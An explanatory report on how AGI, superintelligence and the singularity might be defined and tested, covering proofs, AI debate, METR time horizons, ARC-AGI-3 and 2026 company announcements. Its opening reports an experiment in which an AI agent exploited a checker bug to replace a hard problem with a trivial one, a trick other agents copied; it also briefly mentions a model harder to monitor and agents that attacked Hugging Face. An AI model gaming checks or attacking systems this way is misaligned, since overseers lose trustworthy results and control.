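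They also have to make sure the system proves the statement they set. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread to other agents. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

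Fixing the bug would solve that problem, but a proof still cannot show that a theorem is important or that its author is good at anything besides mathematics. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is what the users need, so passing the test does not guarantee that the goal has been met.

### Real-world results and debate

Real-world results are the measure closest to the announced goal. If patients who receive a drug in a large randomised trial live longer than those who don't, the drug works, even if no doctor understands why. Genewein and colleagues suggest using open-ended goals, such as scientific progress in general, as tests of superhuman ability. They acknowledge that feedback would be sparse, which makes such tests slow and noisy.

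Judging an AI's skill at strategy by its results could take decades. Suppose an ordinary adviser's decisions succeed half the time and an excellent adviser's 60 percent of the time. Telling them apart reliably takes a record of about 200 separate decisions, which would take 40 years for a government that makes five such decisions a year. Results also depend on things other than ability, as with the profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on.

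Debate is meant to give a verdict sooner. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Each system tries to expose the other's mistakes, and the argument narrows until it reaches a point the judge can check. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

There is some evidence that debate between AIs helps people judge their answers. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, AI debaters argued about a story that the human judges had not read. The judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without the debate. But the debaters' advantage was mainly that they had read the story, which the judges could have understood if they had read it too. A superintelligence might rely on ideas that a judge could not understand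 even with all the information.

Debate can therefore certify an answer only when the dispute depends on something the judge can check. When a long argument contains a small error, the honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step. And if two debaters agree on every consequence of a policy but disagree about whether liberty matters more than equality, the judge has no fact left to check.

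### A Kardashev-style scale

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they used. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a similar scale for AI, from level 0 for fixed automation to level 4 for full AGI and level 5 for superintelligence. It scores systems from 0 to 1 on ten measures, including autonomy, planning, memory, coordination and work done per dollar, and combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean, which penalises uneven systems. With equal weights, a system with nine scores of 1 and one of 0.01 gets 0.63, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.90.

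To count as a superintelligence, a system must also beat teams of human experts in every family of tasks by a statistical margin:

margin = average lead over the experts / standard error of that lead

Chojecki suggests a threshold of 2. The standard error is the standard deviation of the lead across tasks, divided by the square root of the number of tasks, so it shrinks as examiners add tasks. Suppose a system beats the experts by an average of 1 point out of 100, and the standard deviation of the lead is 10 points.

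| Tasks in the family | Standard error | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 points | 0.5 | Fails |
| 400 | 0.5 points | 2 | Passes |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | 10 | Passes easily |

The system is no better in the last row than in the first. The margin can show that a lead on these tasks is unlikely to be luck, but not that the lead is large, and a superintelligence is supposed to be far better than people. Examiners could also require a minimum lead, such as 20 points, but they would have to justify the number.

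The ten measures don't solve this problem, because Chojecki caps each at a reference level, which may be that of an expert team. A system that matches the experts and one that is far better would then both score 1.

Requiring success in every family can also exclude a system that should pass. If its true lead is three standard errors in each of 20 independent families, it has an 84 percent chance of passing any one but only about a 3 percent chance of passing all 20. Using more tasks in each family would reduce this risk, but it would also let systems with smaller leads pass.

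Level 5 also requires, among other things, that in at least 80 percent of task families the system's self-improvement is not slowing down. A system that outperformed everyone at everything but had stopped improving would not qualify. Level 5 therefore mixes superintelligence with recursive self-improvement.

Some of Chojecki's safeguards would improve almost any test. To get credit for improving itself, a system must do better than a frozen copy on the same tasks. In one example, its score rises from 0.78 to 0.84 while the copy's rises from 0.78 to 0.80, so only 0.04 of the gain counts. If a new tool is supposed to explain the gain, examiners remove the tool and check whether the gain disappears. However, Chojecki has not released the tasks, and the paper's results for four types of agent are invented to show how a report might look.

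The paper also offers a proof that a level 3 system, or "baby AGI", will eventually reach level 5. The proof assumes that every measure below its threshold keeps improving at no less than some fixed rate, and that the lead over human experts also grows at no less than a fixed rate until it is large enough to pass. The conclusion follows from those assumptions, but whether real systems would keep improving in this way is disputed.

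## Whether the systems of 2026 meet any of the definitions

In the second half of 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta announced the singularity, AGI or superintelligence. None offered a definition that an outsider could test, so checking the claims means first working out what each speaker meant.

### The announcements

Altman made his remark about being "in the singularity" on an episode of the podcast "Relentless" released on 25 July. Zahn quotes him as calling it "the moment that we used to talk about at the lunch table", but Altman did not define the term. Being "in" the singularity suggests a period rather than a point in time, so the remark fits the gradual singularity described by Kurzweil and in Altman's own 2025 essay at least as well as it fits Zahn's reading, self-improving AI. If Altman meant a gradual singularity, his claim is hard to refute, because Kurzweil thought the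 period had already begun by 2005.

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, closed a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Earlier in the briefing he had been more cautious about when AGI arrived, saying "I think it might be about this model". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him as adding "I think we're there", while leaving readers to decide for themselves. Constantin gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", whereas the definition in the company's charter is about economically valuable work.

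Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote a few days later that "AGI has arrived". But in another podcast interview around that time, Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). If the term is that poorly defined, the announcement by OpenAI's president conveyed very little.

Wang's post of 22 November was a forecast. He wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", and that models will clearly have the intelligence to do all AI research themselves. Lichtenberg also quotes him as saying that the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and no longer intelligence. Wang therefore seems to think a system can be intelligent before it performs well. Bostrom's definition is based on performance, so intelligence alone would not satisfy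 it. A system that lacks the know-how of a field does not outperform the experts in it.

### The experts who disagreed

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, thought Brockman's claim was false. He told Information Age he was confident that someone would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejected the claim, arguing that no definition is stable enough to judge it by. She asked of the phrase "generally smarter than humans", "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

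Other researchers think AGI came earlier, or needs something Astra lacks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because one could ask them to do an open-ended set of things. Those models were barely articulate, but he treats generality and ability as separate dimensions. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, says that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better from far less reading. This standard is close to Chollet's definition, and a model trained on much of the internet does not meet it, however well the model performs.

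These experts mostly agree about what Astra can do, but Agüera y Arcas judges it by its breadth, Bach by how efficiently it learns, and Walsh by whether it avoids silly failures. Better measurements would therefore change Walsh's mind more easily than the others'.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work an AI agent can do. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent about six times on each task and fits a curve:

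chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent's chance of success is one half. If β were 1, an agent with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed on 96 percent of one-hour tasks, 80 percent of tasks of just under seven hours, and 9 percent of 270-hour tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked. They estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold per year. At that pace it would pass a working year of 2,000 hours in autumn 2028. They also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation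 tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A horizon of 27 hours therefore does not mean that a model works alone for 27 hours. It also does not mean that the model has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

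The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the 27-hour estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27-hour estimate anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

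A more serious doubt is whether the horizon carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80 percent success with data from inside AI companies. Horizons projected from general ability scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed on its own staff's tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from the projection, since Naam is not comparing METR's direct measurements. Some may also arise because METR's contractors start with no knowledge of the project, so they might need a day for something an employee does in an hour. But a factor of 33 is too large to dismiss, and METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs.

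Some of METR's newest tasks require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, an improvement on models a year earlier, which were "clearly below" it. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results did not surprise him.

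### Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gain of five points in two months was about twice that pace.

Epoch sets the scale relative to other models, so no score on it marks the level of a person, let alone a superintelligence. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that showing AI progress is speeding up requires a scale on which each point is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of heat, and that no measure of AI ability has this property. If points at the top of the index are easier to gain than points in the middle, progress will seem to accelerate when it hasn't.

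This objection also applies to METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, because it relied on a similar index. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 times, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

### ARC-AGI-3

Brockman drew attention to Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test. This version consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and the rules by experiment. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who finished it. Because this leaves out everyone who gave up, the baseline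 is somewhat harder to beat than the median participant.

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software around the model, and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. With OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning setting at "none".

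OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game with the company's own settings. No leading model had got past the first level with the standard settings.

Many people then compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, which is still an eightfold rise in one generation.

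Which of Astra's scores is fair depends on whether the test is meant to measure the model or the whole system. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that preserves reasoning makes the comparison with them more equal. Most definitions of AGI are also based only on what a system can do, and OpenAI's customers can use the system with its memory. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. That is a reasonable requirement for a system meant to cope with unfamiliar conditions, though a test of people would not require them to lose their memory between moves.

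With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817 and covered only some of the benchmark's 135 games, so it cost more than $139 a game, while ARC Prize paid participants less than $18. ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress" but adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite endings, while much of what people do has neither.

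### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, comes closer to covering all of human cognition. It takes ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, weights them equally, and defines AGI as a score of 100 percent, the level of a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
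| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

A gain of thirty points in two years is fast, but none of it came from memory storage. GPT-5 could not retain what it learned from one day to the next unless its software supplied notes. These scores are more than a year old and are a poor guide to Astra, whose visual and reasoning abilities are probably much better, though it is less clear whether its memory has improved. Astra has some long-term memory if compressing and rereading old conversations counts, but Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tests partly to distinguish such substitutes from the real ability.

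Adding up the ten scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a person with no working memory would be severely impaired, however good they were at mathematics, and uses averages that are lower when scores are uneven. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, GPT-5 gets 0 because it scores 0 for storing memories. A single point for that ability would raise its geometric mean to 49 percent, but its ordinary total only from 57 to 58. Such a large change from one point makes the geometric mean a poor guide to progress, though it does identify the ability that matters most.

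### The proofs and the failures

Wang was reacting to the strongest evidence of superhuman ability so far. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November that VP differs from VNP. The problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP and dates from the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any square grid of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

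In these two cases AI did what the whole mathematical profession had failed to do for decades. For two problems in one field, that meets even DeepMind's standard of beating a large organisation of experts. It is also the best evidence yet of quality superintelligence, since more mathematicians or more time had not been enough. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of autonomy. According to Giella, Alpöge wrote that he guided Claude through the proof before it "began to leave me in awe", so the achievement was a joint one.

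Models still struggle with TASTE, which tests how well they judge AI safety proposals. The best score in August was 60 percent. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, an updated version of Astra, scored below chance. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time, so none of these results clearly differs from guessing, though all fall well short of human researchers.

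Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had language models steer a simulated humanoid robot through ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. That is remarkable for a program not built to control robots, but it would be a poor result for a warehouse worker. Astra is better at using a computer. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill, and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes.

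### The verdicts

The table applies eight of the definitions to the public systems of late 2026.

| Definition | Verdict | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity as accelerating growth | Not met | The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, far below Nordhaus's 20 |
| Singularity as an intelligence explosion | Undecidable so far | AI speeds up AI research, but the data cannot show whether the gains will grow or shrink from round to round |
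| Singularity as the failure of prediction | Not met | Forecasters mostly erred in one direction, and some have corrected themselves |
| AGI: matches the median person at most cognitive tasks | Met, if "most" means more than half | Models match skilled professionals at many tasks that the median person cannot do at all |
| ASI: beats a large expert organisation in virtually every field | Not met | METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful |
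| AGI in OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not met | OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided |
| Superintelligence in S. 2938 | Undecidable | The bill does not say how long "long stretches" are or which risks are "unprecedented" |
| All-powerful | Not met | OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face |

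The verdict on the median person is the most open to dispute, because nobody has drawn up the list of tasks and a determined sceptic could write one on which Astra loses. But the median adult can't write software, read a contract in a foreign language or follow a proof, and any broad list would contain many tasks like these. Walsh's eight-year-old doesn't change the verdict, because a definition that says "most" allows for trivial failures. Some definitions, however, require parity in every ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies one of these and concludes that the systems of 2025 do not match a well-educated adult.

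AI research is only one kind of economically valuable work, but it is a reasonable test of the definition in OpenAI's charter because AI companies understand it well and have strong reasons to automate it. If their agents need help with more than half of AI research tasks, those agents are unlikely to outperform people at most other jobs, many of which are physical.

Even forecasters who expect very rapid progress think the intelligence explosion has not happened yet, but of the definitions here, it could be met soonest. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a later stage to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At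 that stage, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones.

An official could argue either way about whether Astra is a superintelligence under S. 2938. Astra can pursue long tasks, and it arguably matches people in most domains if Congress meant the comparison to be with ordinary adults. Fried reports that OpenAI also gave Astra its "critical" rating for cybersecurity and acknowledged that it was harder to monitor than earlier models.

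### Whether crossing a threshold matters

Narayanan and Kapoor think arguments over such verdicts matter much less than people suppose. In their 2025 essay "AGI is not a milestone", they argue that no level of general ability suddenly produces large effects. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test left no doubt that something had changed. A company that announces AGI gives businesses no reason to change their plans and governments no guidance about safety. The effects of AI depend on people building products and reorganising their work around them, which takes years or decades. If AGI were defined by its effects instead, people could recognise it only long afterwards.

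Events in the three months since Brockman's announcement fit this view. The economy did not change abruptly, and his listeners could disagree about whether AGI had arrived without doing anything differently. But so short a period is only weak evidence, because people who believe in thresholds also expect companies to take time to adopt new tools.

Some thresholds do have immediate consequences. When OpenAI found that Astra might reach the company's "critical" level in cybersecurity, it delayed the release and then restricted the most dangerous abilities to a small group of testers. A hacker could use such abilities immediately, without waiting for hospitals and ministries to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this example, because the threshold concerns one specific ability and the company had decided beforehand how to respond, whereas the term "AGI" doesn't imply any particular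 response.

The best reply to them is that a steady improvement in AI's ability can suddenly speed up AI research when the work is close to fully automated. Suppose AI does a share s of the work almost instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Raising the share from 50 to 51 percent increases the pace only from 2 times to 2.04, while raising it from 98 to 99 percent doubles the pace, from 50 times to 100. A company could therefore go from having useful AI assistance to something like an intelligence explosion within a few months.

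This works only if AI can take over nearly everything. Waiting for experiments to finish could stop progress from accelerating sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits of this kind, while Lifland and colleagues expect AI to find ways around many of them. An AI company could test who is right by recording what share of a project's time its researchers spend waiting for chips, and whether that share shrinks as the models improve.
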